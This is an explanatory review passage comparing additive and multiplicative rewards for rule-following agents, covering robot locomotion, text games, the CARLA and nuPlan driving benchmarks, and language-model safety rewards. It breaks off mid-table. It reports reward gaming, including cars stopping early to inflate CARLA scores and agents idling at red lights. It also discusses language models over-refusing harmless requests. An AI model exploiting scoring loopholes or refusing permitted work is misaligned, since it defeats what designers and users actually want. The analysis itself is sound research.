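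In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) found a subtler form of the problem when they applied the method to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. Designers usually discourage heavy power use with a penalty, and the factor 1 − δ shrinks that penalty as well as the task reward. If a step earns 3 points for the task and loses 1 for power, a violation with δ = 0.5 halves both, so the total falls from 2 to 1. The violation still lowers the total, but it also halves the penalty for using extra power, and the movements that use the most power are often those that break limits on torque and speed. If the power penalty is larger than the task reward, the total is negative, so shrinking it makes the violation a net gain.

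They fix this by making every term non-negative. Instead of subtracting the power use ψ, they add a reward of exp(−ψ/μ), which is 1 at zero power and falls towards 0 as power rises. A violation can then only reduce the return. The drawbacks are a flatter signal at the extremes, where the robot gains almost nothing by cutting very high power use to merely high, and an extra constant, μ, to choose. The fix also leaves one problem that Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues raise about penalties. When δ reaches 1, the reward is zero however much power the robot uses, whether the power term is a penalty or a positive reward.

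The trained robot never violated its hard limits and spent up to ten times less time beyond its soft limits than a robot trained without constraints. That comparison tests the whole method, so it can't show how much the positive rewards contributed.

A simpler fix is to add a constant to the reward. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a robot to cross obstacles, adds a survival bonus of 0.5 at every step and sets any total that is still negative to zero. This clipping gives all steps with negative totals the same reward, however bad they were, and a bonus for every step can encourage the agent to prolong an episode. The constant also changes the penalty for a violation, because the factor now multiplies the constant too.

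In the courier example, adding 20 points to each of the original returns raises the threshold between B and C from 2/3 to 26/29, or about 0.90. A robot with c = 0.8, which previously crossed once, now takes the long way round. If the parcels then become ten times as valuable and the constant stays at 20, the threshold falls to 80/110, or about 0.73, and the robot goes back to crossing once. Adding the constant therefore removes the insensitivity to scale that made multiplication attractive. A large enough constant also brings back the problem of the robot doing nothing. If B goes wrong in one round out of ten and c is 0.5, standing still becomes the best policy once the constant exceeds 114.

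A third option is to treat losses separately. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent a "reputation" w between 0 and 1, which falls when the agent breaks a norm. Positive rewards are multiplied by w and negative rewards by 2 − w, so a bad reputation shrinks gains and enlarges losses. If we apply this to the courier's negative returns, with c^V in place of w, policy B scores highest, at −14. But a loss can never more than double, so after a few violations another one adds almost no penalty. D scores −15.5, better than C's −16.5, even though D has three more violations.

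### An agent with nothing to lose

When T is zero, the price T(1/c − 1) is also zero. A courier robot that can't deliver anything, because its gripper is broken or it has no parcels that day, scores zero whether it stays put or wanders through the occupied zone all day. An agent with a high score has more reason to be cautious, and may even stop early to protect that score.

Early in training, an agent's task reward is close to zero, so a multiplicative reward gives it almost no incentive to comply until it starts to succeed. With a large additive penalty, the agent instead learns to avoid penalties first and may never learn the task. Multiplicative scaling is therefore better for getting work done, but worse if violations during training do real harm.

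With a gate (c = 0), a single violation makes the episode's score zero whatever the agent does next, so the agent then has no incentive to avoid further violations or to meet a contrary-to-duty obligation. A graded factor such as c = 0.5 leaves some incentive as long as the return is positive, because another violation still halves the remaining score.

The usual repair is to subtract a separate penalty, which makes the reward T × c^V − λV. To break even, the first violation must then add T(1/c − 1) + λ/c to the task return, an amount that stays above zero even when T is zero. With c = 0.5 and λ = 1, it is T + 2. However, the designer again has to choose λ in the units of the task reward, and a small λ may not be enough when returns are negative. At T = −14, the break-even amount would still be −12, and λ would have to exceed 7 to make it positive.

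*ToolRLA* (2026), a reward scheme for language-model agents that call software tools, multiplies only the components of correctness, so choosing the wrong tool cancels any credit for good parameters. It then adds scores for format and efficiency and subtracts 10 for a compliance violation. The other terms add up to at most 3, so a perfect but non-compliant run scores about −7, while every compliant run scores at least 0. The fixed penalty works here because the designers have bounded the other terms. Adding a term worth up to 11 points would let some non-compliant runs outscore compliant ones.

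### Too little reward to learn from

A factor strict enough to produce the right final policy may also leave the agent too little signal to learn from. An untrained courier might cross the zone ten times a round. With c = 0.5, its factor is about 0.001, so earning 12 points instead of 9 raises its score by only 0.003. With c = 0.9, the same improvement is worth about 1 point, but a fully trained courier would still choose to cross once.

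Chane-Sane and colleagues compared graded and strict versions of their method on Solo, a small four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms covering its joints, posture and contacts. They trained each version in simulation four times:

| Version | Average total reward | Time beyond the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all future reward | 0 | – |
| Every constraint can reduce the factor to zero | 0 | – |
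| Graded factor | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| A competing constrained-learning method | 593.2 | 8% |

They suggest that the strict versions failed because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives any reward to learn from. In the graded version, only collisions and hard foot impacts can reduce the factor to zero. For the other constraints, the largest possible δ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so in any single step they multiply the reward by at least 0.75. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses the same technique for catching and steadying tumbling objects, because soft limits let the agent explore and recover from its mistakes.

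A floor of this kind limits the penalty for a violation. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues state that the best policy under a soft constraint will keep some violations whenever they gain more reward than they lose, and they call these constraints strong preferences, not guarantees. A floor on the whole episode can weaken the penalty drastically. If the courier's factor can never fall below 0.6, for example, policy D scores at least 7.2 and beats B, even if c is close to zero. A floor on each step is safer because the penalties for repeated violations still compound. Ten steps at 0.75 leave about 6% of the later reward.

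Within one step, however, the method counts only the worst violation, so breaking several limits at once brings no larger penalty than the worst violation alone. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lists this as an advantage, since the designer can add constraints without overwhelming the reward. For norms that protect different people, it would be a weakness, because a lesser violation against a second person would add no penalty.

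### Violations on steps that pay nothing

Scaling each step's reward separately works worst when a violation on a step with no reward makes a large reward possible later. If the courier robot crosses the zone on step 3 and hands over the parcel on step 6, the violation doesn't reduce the delivery reward. C scores 9 and D scores 12 for every c, even c = 0, so the robot takes every shortcut.

Applying the factor to the whole episode solves this problem. Constraints as Terminations solves most of it by reducing all later rewards, but it doesn't reduce earlier ones, so a courier that crosses the zone on its way home after the last delivery loses no reward.

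The reputation in HAVA is a compromise. A violation lowers it, compliance restores it step by step, and the designer sets the speed of recovery. Varys and colleagues show why the speed matters in a small grid world where the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. A social norm tells it to keep off the lawn. Three routes lead to the goal, with these discounted returns:

| Steps to regain full reputation | Route with most lawn | Route with less lawn | Route with no lawn |
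|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **86** | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | **75** | 67 |
| 8 | −7 | **73** | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | **67** |

With a four-step recovery, the agent that breaks the norm most regains its full reputation just in time to collect the 100 points. If recovery takes five steps, its reputation at the goal is only 0.26. The compliant route becomes the best only when recovery takes nine steps or more. The designer therefore has to know how long an agent might wait between a violation and the reward that follows. When rewards are sparse, Varys and colleagues advise a recovery period that covers the length of a whole compliant route.

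They also trained a simulated car to cross a busy junction, with rewards for speed every two metres. With recovery times of 4 and 15 steps, the car finished at around step 200, faster than the simulated human drivers, who took 217 to 225 steps. With a recovery time of 45 steps, it finished at step 225, and its driving was not significantly different from theirs in a statistical test. In these runs, a separate component replaced any illegal action with the nearest legal one. When Varys and colleagues removed this component and relied on norms learned from driving data, a car with the same 45-step recovery drove into the junction without giving way, so the lasting factor alone was not enough to secure the most important rule.

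### An early experiment with a text classifier

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) were early to multiply an agent's reward by a learned norm signal. They considered a sum of task and norm rewards hard to tune, because the two may have different scales and an agent that compromises between the two goals can fail at both. Their signal came from a language model trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant well. Given a description of an action, the model returns one raw score for "normative" and another for "non-normative".

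They compared a standard agent, trained on task reward alone, with three ways of using the scores:

- GG-pos multiplies the task reward by the normative score.
- GG-mix multiplies the task reward by the normative score minus the non-normative score.
- GG-shaped leaves the reward alone. It multiplies the agent's own score for each available action by that same difference, and then samples an action from the adjusted scores.

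These multipliers use raw scores that can take any value, so unlike a compliance factor between 0 and 1, they can exceed 1 or turn negative. In GG-mix, a negative factor turns a reward into a punishment, as the designers intended. In GG-shaped, it can have the opposite effect, because the agent's action scores can be negative too. An action that the agent scores at −2 and the classifier at −1 ends up at +2, so an unpromising and improper action becomes more likely.

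The agents played in three text worlds. Crowdworkers wrote the action descriptions, and the program picked one of three phrasings at random each time. Al Nahian and colleagues trained every agent five times in each world and measured normative actions as a share of all normative and task actions.

In Playground World, a child gets ready for a team game and can help or annoy teammates along the way. Every agent reached the maximum task reward. GG-pos and GG-shaped chose normative actions about 40% of the time, while the standard agent learned to complete the task without them.

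In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery, and violence is the shorter way to do it. The standard agent preferred violence. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route, and GG-shaped took it more often than not. All of them earned the full task reward. The results depended a good deal on wording. GG-mix strongly preferred normative actions with two sets of phrasings, but it learned a mixture of normative and non-normative actions with a third set, which the classifier partly misjudged.

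In Clerk World, a post office worker earns a small reward for each form it stamps and a larger one for finishing. It can also help customers and a colleague, but each time it helps, it loses the reward for a randomly chosen form. Like the standard agent, GG-pos and GG-mix learned almost no helpful acts. GG-shaped helped far more often but earned only about 40% of the highest task score observed.

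In Clerk World, helping a customer earns no task reward. The formula multiplies task reward by the classifier's score, so GG-pos and GG-mix received no normative reward for helping. This points to a different problem from the one Al Nahian and colleagues describe. They suggest that the normative reward "doesn't make up for lost reward due to altruistic actions", which implies that the bonus was too small. But doubling the classifier's scores would have doubled the reward for stamping and added nothing for helping. The same formula could work in Superhero World because both the violent and the peaceful actions led to results that earned task reward.

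The formula doesn't explain why GG-pos often performed the helpful acts in Playground World, which were optional and also earned no task reward. The agent gave up little by performing them there, so the behavior may be a by-product of training rather than a response to reward. The classifier was also unreliable. On average, it rated shooting the robbers slightly more normative than persuading them to surrender, which makes it harder to attribute the success of GG-pos and GG-mix in that world to the norm signal.

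### Changing the choice of action instead of the reward

GG-shaped is an example of policy shaping, in which a second source of advice adjusts the agent's preferences among actions. The adjustment applies whether or not an action earns a reward, so it can favour a helpful act that earns none. It can also be applied to an agent that has finished training.

The artificial conscience that Hendrycks and colleagues built for text adventures uses subtraction, which avoids the sign problem. When the classifier judges an action immoral, the agent lowers that action's Q-value by 10, which in these games amounts to a ban. They compared this with subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action. The immorality score adds up the severity of an agent's immoral actions in an episode:

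| Method | Immorality | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in the reward, perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Policy shaping did better, especially with perfect labels. But the two methods differed in strength as well as kind, and a reward penalty larger than 0.5 might have closed some of the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that the penalty has the advantage that it can reflect what an action led to, while policy shaping requires judging the action beforehand.

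*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies policy shaping only after training. The method averages the agent's action probabilities with a classifier's, giving the classifier a weight of α. Unlike a large subtraction, an average can't rule out an action. If the agent would take an action with probability 0.9 and α is 0.5, the final probability is at least 0.45.

The test used ten text games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels actions for deception, killing and other wrongs. The ordinary trained agent earned 29.7% of the available points and scored 162 for violations, on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 100. With α = 0.5, violations fell to 100, but points also fell, to 15.6%. With the classifier in full control, violations were 95 and points were 11.9%, about as many as the random agent earned.

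Mujtaba and colleagues stress that their method needs no retraining and can target a single kind of wrongdoing. With the classifier in full control, the score for killing fell to 50. However, an agent trained with an artificial conscience achieved a better trade-off between total violations and points. It scored 106 for total violations and kept 27.7% of the points, presumably because it had time during training to find other ways of earning them.

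## Driving rewards: progress multiplied by infraction factors

Researchers who train cars in simulation have used both penalties and factors to enforce traffic rules. Many early rewards were sums of terms for speed, lane position and steering, minus a fixed penalty for a crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked whether the penalties in published work were large enough to make safe driving worthwhile.

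### How much crashing a reward tolerates

One review covered 19 publications and examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight teams explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably.

Knox and colleagues then compared a trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Hardly anyone would choose the second trip, but it had the higher return under seven of the nine rewards they could test. A reward that adds its terms produces this ranking whenever half a trip is worth more than the crash penalty. If a 10 km trip earns 100 points and a crash subtracts 40, the crashed trip scores 50 − 40 = 10 and the parked car scores 0.

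A penalty above 50 puts these two trips in the right order, but it may still tolerate far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues measured the tolerance with an indifference point, the crash rate at which a reward function rates driving and staying parked equally. If a share p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, the indifference point solves

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

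With a penalty of 150, the crashed trip scores −100 and the successful one 100, so p is 0.5. At that rate, the car completes one trip for every crash, which is 15 km per crash. If the reward contains only progress and a crash penalty, this distance is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, here 150/10. Requiring a million kilometres between crashes would therefore take a penalty of 10 million points, 100,000 times the value of the trip.

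Knox and colleagues compared the indifference points with the rates of police-reported collisions among American drivers. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and even the strictest allowed a crash rate 2,000 times that driver's. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply, but neither point explains much of a gap that large.

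Designers had a reason to keep penalties low, since a realistic penalty may teach a car that can't yet drive to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept this but argue that the reward should still express the risk people would tolerate. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small collision weight that rises to its true value as the driving improves.

### The CARLA driving score

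Several driving benchmarks multiply instead. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard on which research teams compete. A car's score on a route is

driving score = R × P,

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P is an infraction penalty that starts at 1. Under the rules in force until 2025, each infraction multiplied P by a fixed factor, so the score was T × c^V with a separate c for each kind of infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* set c at 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finished its route but ran one red light and hit one pedestrian scored 100 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 35.

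This score also fails the parked-car test. A car that completes half its route and hits another vehicle scores 50 × 0.6 = 30, while a parked car scores 0. No factor can make the crash score lower than parking, because a product of non-negative numbers is never negative. Even a gate, which multiplies the score by 0, only makes the two equal, so any chance of finishing without a crash gives driving a higher expected score than parking. This matters less on a leaderboard, where every entrant has to drive, than in a training reward or a decision about whether to put a car on the road.

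Infraction factors also compound quickly on long routes. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) simulated the score of a car that faces 90 hazardous scenarios, about as many as on a leaderboard route, and has an 84% chance of handling each one correctly. The car fails about 14 times, and because each failure multiplies its score by 0.65, it scores 0.6 out of 100.

### When stopping early pays

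Suppose a car has completed a share x of its route and will commit exactly one more violation, with infraction factor c, if it continues to the end. Without earlier violations, stopping scores 100x and finishing scores 100c, so continuing gives a higher score only if c exceeds x. Earlier violations don't affect the choice, because they scale both scores equally. For example, if the car has completed 80% of the route and will run a red light if it continues, stopping scores 80 and finishing scores 70. To make up for the red light's factor of 0.7, the car would need about 34 more percentage points of route completion, but only 20 remain.

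The old formula favoured stopping even on an open road with no particular hazard in view. A car that runs one red light per kilometre on a 10 km route has 30 × 0.7³ = 10.3 points after 3 km, but only 100 × 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8 points at the end. If a car's violations multiply its score by I per kilometre on average, the score peaks after 1/ln(1/I) kilometres, or at the end of the route if that comes first. For I = 0.7, the peak is at 2.8 km, whether the route is 5 km or 50 km long.

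Competitors worked this out. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, describe the camera-based system that won the sensor track of the 2024 CARLA challenge. They tracked the distance travelled and halted the car after a set number of metres, waiting until it was steering straight so that it would not stop in an intersection and be hit. The choice of distance made a large difference:

| Stopping distance | Driving score |
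|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

The winning entry completed only 18% of the route on average. When Renz and colleagues submitted the 2,100 m version three more times, it scored between 5.3 and 6.8, so the difference between the last two rows is probably noise.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, called this incentive a design flaw. Their system came second on the same track, completing 11% of the route. On 20 validation routes, their car scored 0.70 when it drove as far as it could (70% of the route on average) and 4.81 when it stopped after one kilometre.

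Engineers programmed the stop in both systems. The cars had learned to drive by imitating a rule-based driver and never received the score as a reward. A reinforcement learning agent trained on the score would have the same incentive and could learn the strategy without being programmed to use it.

### How CARLA changed the formula

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed counting infractions per kilometre instead of in total. The expected score then rises in proportion to the distance driven. Their test also used harsher factors to keep scores in the old range (0.1 instead of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian). The car that kept going scored 5.02, and the one that stopped scored 0.98. But uneventful kilometres dilute a serious violation. With the original factor of 0.5, one pedestrian collision on a 10 km route would lower the score by only 7%.

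The organisers chose another solution. When CARLA announced version 2.1 of the leaderboard for March 2025, it said that participants' aim had become finding "the best possible moment to stop". CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* keeps the product R × P but defines the infraction penalty as

P = 1 / (1 + Σ kⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and kⱼ is a coefficient for their severity. A first infraction costs nearly the same as before:

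| Infraction | Old factor | New coefficient k | New factor for a first infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The revision mainly reduces the penalty for later infractions. A car that runs ten red lights used to keep 2.8% of its score and now keeps 20%. If it runs one per kilometre on a 10 km route, it now scores 13.6 after 3 km and 20 at the end, so it does best to finish. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes the revision as a strong incentive to complete the route.

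Stopping early can still pay off for a car that foresees a single violation near the end of its route, although the organisers wrote that early stopping would no longer be a valid strategy. If the car has a clean record and is certain to run one red light ahead, finishing scores 100/1.4, or about 71, so stopping scores higher once the car has completed more than 71% of the route. The organisers' claim does hold for a car that commits violations at a steady rate.

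The new formula also penalizes repeated violations less. The task gain needed to offset a violation is now kT/(1 + kV), which for a red light is 0.4T with a clean record and about 0.13T after five earlier ones. In the courier example, suppose the first crossing lowers the score by 10%. Under ordinary multiplication with c = 0.9, policy C scores 8.1 and D scores 7.9, so the robot crosses once. Under the new formula, C still scores 8.1 but D scores 8.3, so the robot takes every shortcut. This leniency helps a leaderboard distinguish between very imperfect cars, but it is less suitable for a norm whose fifth violation does as much harm as the first.

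### Multipliers for some rules and weights for others

The nuPlan simulator replays real traffic recordings in scenes of 15 seconds. Its closed-loop score, as Jaeger and colleagues give it, combines multiplication and addition:

score = (product of the multipliers) × (weighted average of the other measures).

The multipliers cover at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and making progress. An at-fault collision, for example, reduces the whole score to zero. The weighted average covers time to collision (weight 5), which measures how close the car comes to hitting something, route completion (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2).

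Where a rule appears in the formula determines whether a car can compensate for breaking it. A car that gets no credit for obeying the speed limit but is otherwise perfect scores 12/16, or 75 out of 100. No amount of progress makes up for an at-fault collision.

NAVSIM, a related benchmark that scores short planned trajectories, has the same structure. Its first version, from 2024, uses

collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

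The second version, from 2025, adds multipliers for driving direction and traffic lights, and puts lane keeping into the average. It also excuses a violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same one. This is a rough way to allow for exceptions, such as crossing a line to pass a parked van.

### CaRL: scaling the progress made at each step

Jaeger and colleagues used multiplication to train a car as well as to score it. Their system, CaRL, receives the positions of the road and other traffic directly from the simulator, and its reward at each time step is

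r = RC × ∏p − T.

RC is the percentage of the route completed during that step, and ∏p is the product of several factors between 0 and 1. T is a terminal penalty here, not the task return. Minor violations reduce the factors, and major ones end the episode:

| Event | Consequence in CARLA |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in opposing lanes | factor of 0 |
| Drifting from the lane centre | factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
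| Speeding | factor falls from 1 to 0 over the first 8 km/h above the limit |
| Coming within a second of a predicted collision | factor of 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Breaking any of six comfort limits | factor falls by 1/12 for each limit, for the next 500 steps |
| Collision or running a red light | episode ends and T = 1 |
| Running a stop sign, leaving the road, straying over 30 m from the route or blocking for over 90 seconds | episode ends and T = 0 |

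The speeding factor shows how multiplying the reward at each step can deter a violation. At a limit of 30 km/h, driving at 31 gives 3% more progress per step, but the factor of 0.875 cuts the reward for that step by 12.5%.

Scaling each step also removes most of the incentive to stop early, because a later violation can't reduce the reward the car has already earned. Under the old driving score, the car that has completed 80% of its route and will run a red light at the 85% mark should stop. If it continues under CaRL's reward, it keeps its 80 points, earns 5 more on the way to the light and loses 1, for a total of 84. Stopping gives a higher total only if less than 1 point of progress lies between the car and the violation.

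The same feature weakens the deterrent. A car that crashes halfway keeps 49 points, so under this reward too, crashing scores higher than staying parked. T would have to exceed 50 to reverse that. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that an agent early in training doesn't lose points for starting to drive.

A crash lowers the total reward mainly because the car can make no further progress. Without discounting, a collision at the 10% mark loses the car 91 points, while one at the 99% mark loses it 2. The driving score has the opposite pattern, since its factors remove more points from a car that has gone further. CaRL discounts rewards by 1% per step, so the agent mostly weighs the next few hundred steps, and the difference between early and late crashes is smaller than in these totals.

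As with the courier, scaling each step's reward separately does not penalize violations on steps that earn nothing, such as when the car brakes violently to a halt. Jaeger and colleagues reduce this weakness by applying some factors for 500 steps, so a violation also lowers the reward for later progress.

Soft factors also allow justified exceptions. If a car has to use the opposing lane for 2% of the route to get round an obstacle, it loses those 2 points but can still earn the rest. Jaeger and colleagues intend the car to break a soft rule when doing so avoids a collision.

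### The comparison with a summed reward

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, an earlier driving agent. Roach's reward is a sum of terms for matching the target speed, position and orientation set by a hand-written planner.

That sum had a loophole at traffic lights. A car stopped at a red light is at exactly the planner's target speed, so it gets the speed reward on every step. Lights in CARLA are red most of the time, and some cars learned to sit through a green light and wait for the next red. Many later stopped doing this, but they still slowed down when approaching a green light. CaRL's reward doesn't have this loophole, because a route contains only 100 points of progress and a stationary car gets none.

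The product was nevertheless harder to learn from at first. Jaeger and colleagues trained each reward with two mini-batch sizes, the number of recorded steps that the algorithm uses for one update. The driving scores, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (product) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, the Roach car stood still on many routes, which earned it good rewards for position and orientation. One suggested explanation is that larger batches smooth the learning process and make it easier to get stuck in this strategy. With each reward at its best setting, the product leads by only 4 points, which is within the spread between runs. The product's practical advantage is that it works with large batches, which make it possible to train on many simulators at once.

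Jaeger and colleagues then increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps and made further changes to the system, and CaRL's score rose from 31 to 64. On the same routes, Roach with its original settings scored 22 and a rule-based driver called PDM-Lite scored 73. CaRL hit 0.36 vehicles per kilometre, compared with 2.42 for Roach. CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach can't be credited to multiplication alone, because CaRL had 30 times as much training data and its reward also differs from Roach's in the hints it gives.

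Jaeger and colleagues had to change the reward for nuPlan, where a scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car completes its route sooner. A car that has finished its route has no progress left to lose. The trained cars drove aggressively and did too little to avoid collisions. The revised reward therefore reduced the progress reward to 40% of its original size and added a survival bonus of 0.4 points per step. Because the scene has a fixed length, the car can't prolong it to collect more. CaRL scored 91.3 when the other traffic followed its recorded paths and 90.6 when it reacted to the car, slightly below the best rule-based planner's 92.8 and 92.1.

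Jaeger and colleagues did better still with a partly additive reward, which added time to collision, comfort and speed compliance to progress, with the same weights as in the nuPlan score. The agent trained on it scored 93.9 and 93.1, beating the rule-based planner in both kinds of traffic, although it also had twice as much training as the first version. In early experiments on CARLA, the same reward made driving worse, because a car that never moves gets the full score for speed, comfort and time to collision. Standing still is much less attractive on nuPlan, because each scene starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed and recorded traffic may run into a car that stops. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the additive version only for getting the highest possible nuPlan score.

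### Factors that never reach zero

CaRL's factor for opposing lanes is 0, so driving there earns no more at that moment than standing still. *Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) presents a newer method that avoids such ties by keeping every factor above 0. It trains a driving policy by offline reinforcement learning, using recorded drives and no practice in a simulator. At each step, the reward multiplies progress by six factors: drivable area, lane position, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort. The comfort factor never falls below 0.5, and the others never fall below 0.1.

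Bad driving therefore reduces the reward for progress but never cancels or reverses it. If a car makes one unit of progress while driving the wrong way, and the factor for that infraction is 0.1, it earns 0.1, which is less than a lawful car earns but more than a stationary one. The reward can still become very small, because three factors at their minimum leave a thousandth of it.

The floors apply only to the product. Selim and colleagues also subtract penalties when the car comes very close to a collision or strays slightly off the drivable area, so the reward for a step can still be negative. The policy plans 3.2 seconds at a time. If the car hits something or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the return for that stretch becomes −5 and the car gets no credit for anything afterwards. Standing still for 3.2 seconds is therefore better than crashing. Multiplication alone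 can't produce this ordering. Over a long trip, the reward from earlier stretches can still outweigh the 5 points.

On the main nuPlan test, the full method scored 91.3 with recorded traffic and 84.3 with reactive traffic. A policy that only imitated the recorded drivers scored 89.8 and 82.4. The method's main innovation is a constraint that keeps the car's plans compatible with how nearby traffic behaved in the recordings. Training with the reward but without this constraint gave 89.4 and 83.4, so the reward by itself made little difference to these scores. Selim and colleagues did not test the reward without the floors.

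## Language models: helpfulness multiplied by safety

When the agent is a language model, an episode is usually a single answer to a prompt, and the agent receives its reward when the answer is complete. The task return is a score for how helpful the answer is, and the norm signal is a score for how well it complies with the developer's safety policy, the written rules on what the model may produce.

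A language model can avoid every violation by refusing to answer, just as a car can by staying parked. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes it as a side effect of stronger safety training. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure it with harmless prompts that sound risky. One XSTest prompt asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program.

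### Rule-based rewards: adding safety to helpfulness

Companies commonly train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank alternative answers, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI took a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a second score for following a safety policy. Under the policy, the chat model should answer some requests, refuse others briefly, and decline others with empathy, such as a request for methods of self-harm.

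The second score starts from propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A grader model reads the answer, and its probability of replying "yes" to proposition i becomes a number φᵢ between 0 and 1. A few more numbers give the probability that the answer belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The total reward is a weighted sum:

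R = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

A negative weight works as an additive penalty, so each kind of fault can have its own λ.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four answers of known quality. If the prompt called for a refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with forbidden content. For every pair in which answer a should rank above answer b, the fitting procedure computes the loss

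max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a)),

which is zero only if a leads by at least one point. It then chooses the weights with the lowest average loss. Since R includes the helpfulness score, the weights must be large enough to outweigh any extra helpfulness that a forbidden answer offers. This is the search for a sufficient λ again, but on a sample of answers, so it guarantees nothing about answers unlike those in the sample.

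In a human evaluation, the fitted sum came close to the best result on both measures:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human rankings that cover safety | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The second model was cautious largely because of its data. An earlier version had refused every harmless prompt in the test set. The annotators' examples included too few refusals ranked as bad, so the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as high as a helpful answer. Mu and colleagues added more bad refusals to the data before training the version in the table.

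They also tried setting the weights by hand on a smaller model. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten cut unsafe answers from 3.8% to 1.4% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 9.7% to 12.3%. With fitted weights, the figures were 5.5% and 6.3%. (The appendix appears to have swapped the two column headings, and these figures follow the paper's text.)

### Safe-completions: the reward as a product

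*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the multiplicative reward OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models such as o3 had learned to either comply or refuse based on the request. Yuan and colleagues show how brittle this was with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 fully answered the neutrally worded prompt but refused the one that sounded slightly more malicious. The problem is worst for dual-use requests, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

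The new method judges the answer instead. In a first stage, the model imitates examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives general information without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, two reward models each score the final answer from 0 to 1:

- The safety score s is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy and 0 if it violates the policy severely or definitely. Minor and borderline violations fall in between.
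- The helpfulness score h is high if the answer helps either directly or indirectly. Direct helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness means supporting the user's wellbeing and underlying goals, for example with safe alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal.

The reward is their product:

r = h × s.

The reward multiplies helpfulness by the safety score, which serves as the compliance factor. Neither score can be negative, so a violation can't make a negative reward less negative, as it could for the robots with power penalties. Because indirect helpfulness also counts, the model can still earn reward when no direct answer would be safe, and a considerate refusal can earn more than a curt one.

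Yuan and colleagues also changed the test in the policy on illicit behaviour from whether a request seeks advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but it should still refuse if the user states an intention to do harm.

### Three answers under both rules

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into locked cars, and the model can give one of three answers, with these invented scores:

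| Answer | h | s | h + 0.2s | h + 2s | h × s |
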